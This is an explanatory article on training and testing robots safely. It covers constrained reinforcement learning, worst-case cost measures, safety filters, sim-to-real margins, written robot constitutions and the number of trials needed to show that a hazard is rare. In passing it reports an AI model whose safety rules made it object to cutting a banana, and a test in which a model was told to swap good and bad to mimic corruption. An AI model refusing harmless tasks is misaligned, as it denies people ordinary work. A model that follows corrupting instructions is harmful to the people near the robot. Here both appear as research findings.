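Constrained methods can exceed their limits by a wide margin. Daneshmand and colleagues gave two of them a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, and both stayed within it on the easiest of three simulated robots. On another, the Go1, CPO, which tries to keep each update of the policy within the limit, ended up at 0.96 falls per episode, or 19 times the limit. The Go1 fell more than twice as often during training with CPO as with PPO, which had no limit.

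### What an average hides

A policy that meets its limit may still be dangerous, because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose one warehouse robot bumps lightly into someone, at a cost of 1, in one run out of 10. Another has a serious crash, at a cost of 100, in one run out of 1,000. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per run, so they either both meet a limit on average cost or both exceed it.

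Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst runs. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs don't exceed. In practice, developers sort the runs by cost and average the top ones. Over 1,000 runs, the first robot has 100 bumps and the second has one crash.

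| Runs included | Robot that bumps people | Robot that crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

The average over the worst 10% of runs still doesn't distinguish the two robots, because it combines the crash with 99 harmless runs. Developers have to choose $\alpha$ to suit the rarest event they care about and do enough runs to see it. A test of 100 runs would miss the crash about 90% of the time.

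Current methods can far exceed their safety limits in the worst 10% of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested policies from five standard constrained algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On one task, CPO averaged 19 across all episodes, which is under the limit, but 139 in its worst tenth. Most of the other policies exceeded the limit even on average.

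Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints, including some that targeted the worst episodes directly. On a navigation task with many hazards, the robot stopped making progress before its worst episodes became acceptable. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept most of the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can often be both safe and productive in the same episode. If that is right, a warehouse robot will be hard to train in aisles where nearly every useful route passes close to people, whichever measure of risk its developers choose.

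A limit on CVaR still depends on harm the robot has already caused. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) partly avoids this by giving the policy a warning signal before a collision, so that it can learn from near misses. On physical robots, developers usually add a safeguard that intervenes before harm happens.

### Recovery policies

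A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the robot gets close to danger. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, compares it to the training wheels on a child's bike. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the main experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. They did most of the training on a physical four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kilograms.

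The researchers listed signs that the robot was close to falling, such as a body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, or fast sideways movement. Whenever one of these appeared, a conventional recovery controller took over for a second and steadied the robot. The learner received a penalty for every step spent under this controller, so that it would learn to avoid these states.

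The robot practised an energy-saving walk for 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait for 29 minutes without falling. In the energy-saving task, the recovery controller's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost nothing. Balancing on two legs was harder. The robot had already practised this in simulation, but it fell four times in 28 minutes, and the recovery controller still handled 67.5% of the steps at the end.

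The learner gets little practice during those steps because another controller is moving the robot, so caution can slow its learning. In simulation, the researchers tried a stricter trigger, which switched to the other controller at half the sideways speed. Falls dropped from 335 to 275, a difference that could easily be chance, but the final reward dropped from 1,575 to 677. A better method used a simplified physics model to predict, before the learner got control back, whether it would get into trouble again. Predicting about a third of a second ahead, rather than not at all, reduced falls from 551 to 204, with little loss of reward.

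The method assumes that the recovery policy can save the robot from any state in which it takes over. Daneshmand and colleagues tested what happens when it can't, using a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and a weak recovery policy. In their own runs, 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. They also adapted to the same set-up two older recovery methods, one of them from the 2022 legged-robot experiments. With these, the robot fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, compared with 37,600 for PPO with no recovery policy. The learner kept returning to unsafe states from which the recovery policy failed to save it, and it never learned to stay upright by itself.

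Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm gives the learner credit for the recovery policy's actions. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the main calculation and separately trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only where the recovery succeeded. This reduced falls to 866 on Ant and 830 on the Go1, where PPO fell 21 times as often. That is still a lot of falls for a real robot, and the method needs a working recovery policy to start with.

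### Control barrier functions

A recovery policy takes full control for a while. A safety filter changes the policy's proposed action only as much as it has to, and often not at all. Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For the warehouse robot, $h$ could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter permits an action $u$ only if

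$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\kappa$ is a positive number. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left.

With $\kappa = 2$ per second, a robot with a 1-metre margin may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.25 metres it may approach at 0.5 metres per second, and at zero it may not come any closer. If the policy proposes 2 metres per second with 0.25 metres left, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action, which is to slow down to 0.5 metres per second. The filter doesn't change sideways motion, because it doesn't reduce the margin.

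The guarantee depends on the robot being able to carry out the filter's commands. To follow this rule from 2 metres per second, the robot has to brake at 4 metres per second squared. A dry floor allows 4.9, but the wet floor from the earlier example allows only 1.96, so the robot would slide into the half-metre zone there. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.9 would prevent this, but each time the robot approached someone, it would have to start slowing down with 2.2 metres of margin left instead of 1. It would make fewer deliveries per hour and so get less practice. Changing $\kappa$ also doesn't help if the robot hasn't detected the person.

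Robots that work by touch are harder to protect. Zhang and colleagues explain that the physics changes abruptly as a tool goes from free movement to impact, sticking and sliding, so a single barrier function often stops being valid. Another method, ATACOM, limits a robot to actions that are safe at each step. Robohub, describing the method, points out that a robot can avoid each hazard individually and still be trapped by them together, as an animal can be by a group of predators.

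A filter can also stop the policy from learning to be safe. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a goal. They trained some with a safety filter, some with a reward that penalised unsafe proposals, some with both and some with neither. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
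|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse when the filter was removed than the policy that never had one. During training, it could propose dangerous moves because the filter always corrected them. Most of the improvement came from the safety reward. Adding the filter to that reward during training raised success in unfiltered tests by less than one percentage point, or about four points when the researchers trained and tested with random disturbances. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

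The same team then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both parts and ran it on hardware without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier made it catch its feet and stumble. The team demonstrated these behaviours but gave no failure rate. The experiment shows that caution learned in simulation can carry over to hardware. It doesn't show that a filter makes learning on hardware safe, because all the filtering took place in simulation. The drop from 99.0% to 92.7% is a reason to keep the filter after training.

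### Starting from a policy known to be cautious

Developers often already have a slow, careful policy, perhaps from a simulator. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a policy as a fallback for a learner that tries to improve on it. Their method, SOOPER, tracks penalties for unsafe behaviour. Before each action, it adds the penalties so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of those still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the careful policy. If the total is below the limit, the learner may act. Otherwise the careful policy takes over.

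Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has used up 4. The learner proposes cutting a corner, and doing so and then driving cautiously is estimated to add 5. The total would be 9, so the robot cuts the corner. If the estimate were 7, the total would be 11, and the cautious policy would drive instead.

The estimate comes from several neural networks that have learned to predict how the robot moves. Where their predictions disagree, SOOPER adds a penalty. The learner does its riskier practice in simulations built from these predictions instead of on the real floor. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner gets only the reward that policy is expected to earn. To earn more, the learner has to find behaviour that is both safe and better than the cautious policy's.

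Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout training.

They also proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the car's true motion lies within the model's stated range of uncertainty, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that there are known limits on how sharply the car's motion and costs can change. On the real car, they used disagreement among the networks' predictions to estimate that range of uncertainty. If all the networks had learned from a dry floor, they might make similar wrong predictions on a wet one, and the cautious policy would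 take over too late.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead handle the uncertainty by drawing a number of possible models of how the robot moves. Their method accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays under the limit in every model. Suppose five models predict costs of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 for a new way of driving, and the limit is 10. The average of 5.4 is under the limit, but the method rejects the policy because one model predicts 12. As the robot gathers data, the method discards models that no longer fit the data and can allow faster driving.

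In two simulated balancing tasks, the full method stayed within the limit, but a version that checked only the average model broke it. The full method also stayed within its limit in three repetitions on a race car. That limit was on the energy lost in collisions with a tyre, so the car could touch the tyre and still stay within the limit. That may be acceptable for a toy car and a tyre, but the warehouse robot would need a much stricter limit.

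The proof assumes that developers know how wrong their starting model could be, and that they have at least one policy that is safe under every possibility. If the real robot behaves unlike any of the sampled models, passing all the checks is weak evidence that it is safe. The proof can require a very large number of samples, and Vignola and colleagues used far fewer in practice.

Caution can also permanently rule out good policies. The method is guaranteed to find the best policy only among those it can reach through gradual, safe changes. Suppose a robot has learned to pass a pillar on the left, but passing on the right would be quicker. Gradually shifting its route to the right would send it into the pillar, so it may never try the other side. Both methods also limit expected harm, so they share the problem with averages, and both need someone to put the robot back after every episode.

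### Learning a safe set of movements first

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) reduces the danger by changing what the robot can do while it explores. A two-armed robot on wheels had to wipe a whiteboard and sweep rubbish off a table. It first practised in a rough simulator that took less than 20 minutes to set up and didn't include these tasks. There it learned short movements that each affected mainly one thing, such as where the base stood or whether an arm touched the board. Four general penalties discouraged large actions, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force.

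The robot then learned each task in the real world by choosing among these movements, so even its random choices were usually fairly gentle. Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with SERL, which learns from scratch on the real robot, and RLPD, which also uses data from a simulation of the task. Each method had about 50 minutes of real-world practice on each of four tasks.

| Method | Unsafe events in training, four tasks together | Successes in 40 test runs |
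|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 5 | 33 |
| SERL | 45 | 0 |
| RLPD | 130 | 9 |

With SLAC, the robot learned faster and more safely because it had fewer and more useful movements to choose from. With the other methods, caution mostly slows learning.

SLAC has no formal guarantee of safety. It relies on the simulator having roughly the right surfaces and obstacles, and on the four penalties covering the ways the robot could do harm. A robot trained in a simulator with no people in it won't learn to keep away from them. The set of movements also stays fixed during real practice, so the robot can't learn an action that the penalties have removed. Penalties for large and sudden actions suit a robot that wipes a whiteboard, but they might leave the warehouse robot unable to brake hard.

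## How is safe behaviour made to hold in conditions the robot was not trained on?

A robot that has practised safely in one warehouse may later work in another with a smoother floor, taller loads and staff who walk faster. Its developers can't train it in every building, so they usually vary the training conditions widely enough that a new building's conditions are likely to fall within the range.

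### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation, which OpenAI used for its robot hand, does this in simulation. Developers first choose which of the simulator's settings to vary, such as floor friction, motor delay and the weight of the load, and give each one a range. Before every rollout, the computer draws a value from each range, so the robot practises in a slightly different world each time. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all these worlds:

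$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is one draw of the settings and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected total reward in that world.

Choosing the ranges is the difficult part. Suppose a person may step out 1.5 metres ahead of the warehouse robot, which takes 0.2 seconds to detect them and can't tell how slippery the floor is until it brakes. To be safe in every simulated world, the robot has to pass side passages slowly enough to stop in time on the most slippery floor in the range.

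| Friction range in training | Fastest speed that is safe across the range | Stopping distance on a wet floor (friction 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.7 m/s | 2.4 m |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.0 m/s | 1.4 m |
| 0.05 to 0.6 | 1.1 m/s | 0.5 m |

With the narrowest training range, the robot never practises on a wet floor, and it hits the person when it meets one. With the widest range, it hits nobody, but it drives very slowly past every side passage because it has trained for floors as slippery as ice. A policy with a memory could recover some of the lost speed by detecting when the robot's wheels slip as it pulls away, but that wouldn't help with a patch of oil just before a side passage.

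In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot maker Figure AI describes how it trained its own Figure 02 humanoid to walk. It simulated thousands of the robots at once, each with different physical properties, and exposed them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. This produced years of simulated walking data in a few hours. The resulting policy then ran on 10 physical robots with no further adjustment. Besides randomising the simulation, the company relied on a separate control loop to correct errors in the motor model about a thousand times a second. Figure AI reports that the policy coped with pushes, changes in friction and differences between robots, but it doesn't give the ranges it used for randomisation or the number of falls.

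### Adding a margin for the simulator's mistakes

Even with a sensible range of simulated conditions, a robot can meet a safety limit on average and still be dangerous in some of them. Suppose the simulator draws friction evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the developers allow the robot to hit 10% of the people who step out (a lax limit, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). At 2.2 metres per second, the robot fails to stop for a person 1.5 metres ahead only where friction is below about 0.23. That is 8% of the simulated worlds, so the robot meets the limit. But in a real warehouse where friction is 0.2, it will hit every person who steps out at that distance.

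All the simulated worlds are approximations, so the cost on the real robot can be higher than the simulated average. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real cost is at most the simulated average plus a term that grows with the gap between simulated and real motion. Nobody can measure that gap without running the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the simulated motion varies between different versions of the simulator.

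At each step of training, SPiDR takes the robot's current state $s$ and action $a$ and runs them through $n$ copies of the simulator with different settings. It then trains the policy with an increased cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\left(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary cost, and $s'_{i,j}$ is copy $i$'s prediction of the $j$-th number describing the robot's next state, such as its position or speed. The variance measures how far apart the copies' predictions are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise disagreement.

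Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second and brakes as hard as it can. After 0.2 seconds, its speed is 1.6 metres per second in a copy with friction 0.2, 1.2 with friction 0.4 and 0.8 with friction 0.6. These speeds differ, so the cost goes up. If the robot brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, its speed is 1.8 metres per second in all three copies and the cost stays the same. Training therefore favours a robot that slows down before side passages and seldom has to brake hard. The developers still have to keep $\lambda$ low enough that braking hard adds less to the cost than hitting someone does.

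As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. Policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit on both robots.

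The car performed better with the more cautious SPiDR, because the other policies drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to hardware. With a third method, RAMU, the Go1 followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, although As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings and tuning might have improved it.

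The proof that SPiDR is safe requires the added penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true gap between the simulators and the real world. SPiDR estimates that gap from how much the simulators disagree, which is reasonable when the real world is close to the simulated ones. But, as with SOOPER's networks, a mistake that all the simulators share, such as leaving out a loose floor mat, adds no penalty. SPiDR can tolerate some omissions. In one simulated racing test, the training simulator lacked some effects that were present in the test, and SPiDR was the only method compared that stayed within its limit. However, developers cannot know beforehand which omissions the penalty will cover.

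### Practising on hard cases

When training worlds are drawn at random, the robot spends most of its practice on easy ones. If one world in 10 has a wet floor and, independently, one in 10 has dim light, only one in 100 has both, the combination in which the warehouse robot failed earlier. If a person steps out in a tenth of those rollouts, the robot gets only 10 chances in 10,000 to learn to handle all three together.

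Developers can sample this combination more often, as long as they weight each scenario by its share of real use when they estimate the overall rate of harm.

Starting with the hardest cases can fail, because an untrained policy does badly at every attempt and has no better ones to learn from. A curriculum starts with easier cases and makes them harder as the policy improves. For the warehouse robot, simulated people might at first step out 4 metres ahead, then 3, then 1.5. Developers can also train on variations of failures they have already found, as in *RoboCoEvo*. If the robot hit a dummy kneeling in dark overalls, they would keep some variations of that scene for testing, to check that the robot hadn't learned to brake only for that dummy in that aisle.

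Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a computer to choose the hard cases for training. They first train a policy in the ordinary way. They also train a second network to compress each image of the robot into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar numbers. They then run the policy 1,000 times and mark each run as safe or unsafe. Using these results, they draw one boundary around the compressed situations that look safe with high confidence, and a wider one that also includes doubtful situations. In the second phase of training, the robot starts from positions that tend to lead into the doubtful region between the two boundaries.

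The boundaries also give a low and a high estimate of the chance that a run will be unsafe. Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, controlling the four-legged Ant robot and balancing a pole on a cart.

| Training | Estimated chance of an unsafe run, Ant | Estimated chance of an unsafe run, pole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Second phase from chosen starting positions | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |
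| Second phase of ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Second phase with an adversarial curriculum | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |

Choosing the starting positions clearly worked better than the same amount of additional ordinary practice. It also beat the adversarial curriculum, an older method that disturbs the robot's inputs to make it more robust, but by a smaller margin.

The phrase "probably approximately safe" has an exact meaning. "Approximately" means that some fraction of runs may still be unsafe, and for Ant that fraction could be as high as 18%. "Probably" refers to the risk that the 1,000 sampled runs were unusually good or bad, which Prashant and Easwaran set at one in 1,000. If $k$ of $N$ runs break the safety rule, the boundary has $m$ adjustable numbers and the risk of a misleading sample is $\delta$, the lowest figure the method can support is

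$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+m-1)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With 11 adjustable numbers and 1,000 runs, 50 of them unsafe, $\epsilon$ is 8.9%, although only 5% of the runs were unsafe. With no unsafe runs, $\epsilon$ is still 2.2%.

The guarantee covers new runs of one fixed policy, judged by one safety rule. It assumes that every starting position is safe and that new runs follow the same distribution as the sampled runs. A guarantee from 1,000 runs in a simulated warehouse would therefore apply to the next run in that simulated warehouse, but not to a run in a real one with a different floor. If the developers train the policy further, they have to sample again.

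### One filter for several bodies

The robot's design can also be new. A general model may control arms of many designs, and the same instruction to move the gripper 20 centimetres left can send one arm's elbow into a shelf while another arm clears it. Developers could build a separate safety filter for each design, but that takes time and data.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained a single filter for several two-armed robots. It estimates the value

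$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

where $h(s_t)$ is the distance between the robot and an obstacle at time $t$, negative once they overlap. In words, $V$ is the smallest gap that will ever occur if the robot does its best to avoid a collision from now on. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid one. When a proposed action would make the estimate negative, the filter replaces it with an action from a policy trained to keep clear.

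The network receives a separate description of each moving part of the arm, including its position, speed and distance from nearby objects, so the same network can work on different arms, whether they have six or seven joints. Tabbara and colleagues trained it on four robots at a time and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. In every test they put a drink carton in the robot's path and used a motion planner that didn't account for the carton, so collisions were common without the filter.

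| Robot | Collisions with no filter | Filter trained on this robot | Filter never trained on this robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| **Average** | **64.1%** | **39.8%** | **49.8%** |

On robots the filter had not been trained on, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1% to 49.8%, though collisions rose slightly on the Piper. Training on several robots helped a little, as filters trained on only one averaged a 54.4% collision rate on the others. Each figure for an unfamiliar robot comes from a single trained filter and 250 runs, so differences of a few points between robots mean little.

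The robots may also not have been entirely new to the filter, which relies on an existing vision network whose training data could have included any of them. All the tests took place in simulation, where the program can wait for the filter to finish. A full calculation took 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor Tabbara and colleagues used, but the controller made a decision every 40 milliseconds, so a physical robot would need a faster filter or a slower controller.

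### Written rules for semantic safety

Keeping boxes away from a fire door is a matter of semantic safety, which a robot won't learn from randomised friction. Developers can instead use general AI models' knowledge of what things are and mean, and steer those models with written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution, and they use AI models to write most of it.

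The process begins with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model that handles both images and text proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then describes several situations that fit the new picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and adds a rule that would prevent the bad ones. One rule from the chainsaw picture was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

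Thousands of pictures produce thousands of overlapping rules. A model goes through the list and keeps a rule only if it adds something new and doesn't conflict with the rules already kept. The model can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives the wrong answer and rewording the rule to cover it. For example, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human. Taken literally, this could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires it to minimise harm.

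Developers put the constitution's text before each request and ask the model whether a proposed instruction breaks any of the rules. This doesn't require retraining the model, and people can read the rules and edit them for a particular site. For example, a hospital might need its robots to work close to patients, while a factory might want them to stop whenever someone is nearby.

Sermanet and colleagues measured the effect with ASIMOV, a benchmark made from such pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The score is how often the model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. They also tested the model after telling it to swap good and bad while still obeying its constitution, to simulate a model that someone has corrupted.

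| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Normal | Told to swap good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Act as a good person would, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

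The top average of 84.3% combines two very different conditions. In normal use, the longest constitution raised agreement by only about four points, and a short rule about being a good person did slightly better. These gains may be partly due to wording, because the model with no constitution was asked the vaguer question of whether an instruction was desirable. Long, specific rules helped most when the model's judgement was unreliable, because a rule like "Do not exit the fenced area" keeps its meaning even in a corrupted model, unlike "be good". But the longest constitution, at nearly 300,000 characters, is the length of a short novel, so it is slow for a model to process and tedious for a person to check.

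Some evidence suggests that the rules carry over to new kinds of question. Six rules generated only from pictures of homes and offices raised Gemini's agreement on questions based on hospital injury reports from 89.7% to 94.7%. Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live test, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

Later models are good at identifying danger described in words but less reliable when they have to act on what they see. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. With video instead of text, accuracy at recognising risks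 fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

All the models did badly when they had to apply a particular robot's physical limits to what was in a picture. The researchers gave them rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots that have to react quickly.

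Those scores date from September 2025, and newer models do better. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following physical constraints and detecting people nearby. In a demonstration, it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind doesn't present this kind of stopping as a substitute for conventional protection, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes it as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

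Newer tests also more closely reflect the decisions a robot has to make. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe requests, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Good scores on any of these tests do not by themselves show that a physical robot will behave well.

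### Can safety training erode general skill?

Instead of adding rules to each request, developers can train a general model further on examples of safe behaviour, a form of post-training. This changes the same network the robot uses to fold laundry and load dishwashers, so it could damage those skills. A robot that has practised stopping near people thousands of times might start to hesitate whenever it sees a coat on a hook. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question how far post-training can improve safety without eroding a model's general competence.

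Jindal and colleagues report an encouraging result with a Gemini Robotics model. They added just 200 pictures, paired with physical constraints, to its training mixture. These examples taught the model to list every object, mark whether each one satisfied the constraint, and only then point to the safe ones. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for pointing to anything forbidden.

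The trained model broke fewer constraints than any of the major models it was compared with, and its written reasoning became about half as long. Its general accuracy at pointing to objects didn't change significantly, which is good evidence that a small amount of safety training doesn't have to harm a closely related skill. A fair test of general competence would also need to include skills unrelated to the new examples, such as tying a knot or carrying a full cup.

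Results from language models are mixed. Huang and colleagues found a trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, while Guan and colleagues found that models trained to reason about safety became harder to trick and also refused fewer harmless requests (both cited by Jindal and colleagues). Training a model to control robots could also weaken the effects of its earlier safety training. In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, so the effects of its earlier safety training seem to have lasted.

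Developers can check whether a round of safety training has eroded earlier behaviour by repeating old tests afterwards, as they do to find other regressions. For a general model, these tests can't cover every task, because people will ask it to do things that nobody has listed.

### New values and new kinds of situation

A policy trained on friction values from 0.2 to 0.6 may never have been trained at exactly 0.37, but it has been trained at values just above and below. Neural networks usually handle such in-between values well, and developers can check this by testing at values they kept out of training. Even a floor with friction slightly outside the range may cause no trouble if the policy has some margin for error.

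Suppose the warehouse starts using forklift trucks. The robot's laser scanner sits at ankle height, so raised forks pass above its beam and the aisle ahead looks clear. The developers varied friction, load, lighting and clothing, but none of those settings adds a forklift, so widening their ranges wouldn't help. SPiDR wouldn't add any caution either, because every copy of its simulator would predict the same clear aisle.

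A general model would probably recognise the forks in a camera image and identify them as dangerous, because its training data included text about forklifts and pictures of them. The robot would still need a policy that turns this information into the right movement in time. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks among the known limitations in its model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model small enough to run on the robot itself.

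Once developers know about the forklifts, they can add them to the simulator, write a rule about them and collect examples. Parada reports that the latest on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. But someone first has to notice that the situation is new. If a policy was trained in a simulator, developers can look up which settings they varied. Sinha and colleagues point out that for a model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to say what would count as out-of-distribution.

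## How many trials would show that a hazard is rare?

Rachman and colleagues' robot, which acts as intended 99% of the time, makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. To make only one mistake a year, it would need an error rate of one in 3.65 million. Its developers might achieve that rate, but they would struggle to prove it, because a robot that fails once in a thousand movements will usually make no mistakes in a short test, just like one that fails once in a million.

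### The limit from a clean record

Suppose the warehouse robot harms someone in a fraction $p$ of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs in a row without harm is $(1-p)^n$. A robot with a high $p$ is unlikely to get through many runs cleanly, so a clean record counts against high values. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

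$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

| Trials, all without harm | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm | Time for one robot at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 weeks |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 5.7 years |

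*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics researchers can usually run only 10 to 60 physical trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time. That is enough for the top two rows. If each trial takes four minutes including the reset, as in the earlier time budget for the warehouse robot, the trials in the bottom row would take 23 years.

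The 95% is roughly the share of robots that would fail the 300-trial test if each hurt someone in 1% of runs. About one in 20 such robots would still pass. The chance that a particular robot that passed hurts someone in less than 1% of runs is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely the robot was to be that safe before the test.

A robot that is safer than the standard can still fail this test. One that was twice as safe as the one-in-a-million standard, harming someone in one run out of 2 million, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without harming anyone. To have a 95% chance, it would have to be nearly 60 times as safe as the standard. Developers can allow for one failure, but the limit then rises to about $4.7/n$, so they would need 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. They also have to decide whether to allow a failure before they start,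 since extending a test only when it goes badly gives an unsafe robot a second chance to pass.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the classic version of this argument for self-driving cars. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, gives the basic figures in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

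Showing that a car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer. If it killed 20% fewer people per mile, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference, and by then it would have killed more than 40 people. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Cars already in service can cover such distances, but they do so while sharing the road with the public.

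### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies $n$ identical factors of $1-p$, which is correct only if the trials are independent, the conditions are a fair sample of real use, and the policy never changes.

Developers can easily break the assumption of independence while trying to save time. For example, they might run the robot 30 times in each of 10 warehouse scenes. If it does nearly the same thing every time in a given scene, the 300 trials provide little more information than 10 would, and the limit is closer to 26% than to 1%. A shared fault has a similar effect. If someone knocks a camera out of line on Tuesday morning, the misalignment affects all of that day's trials.

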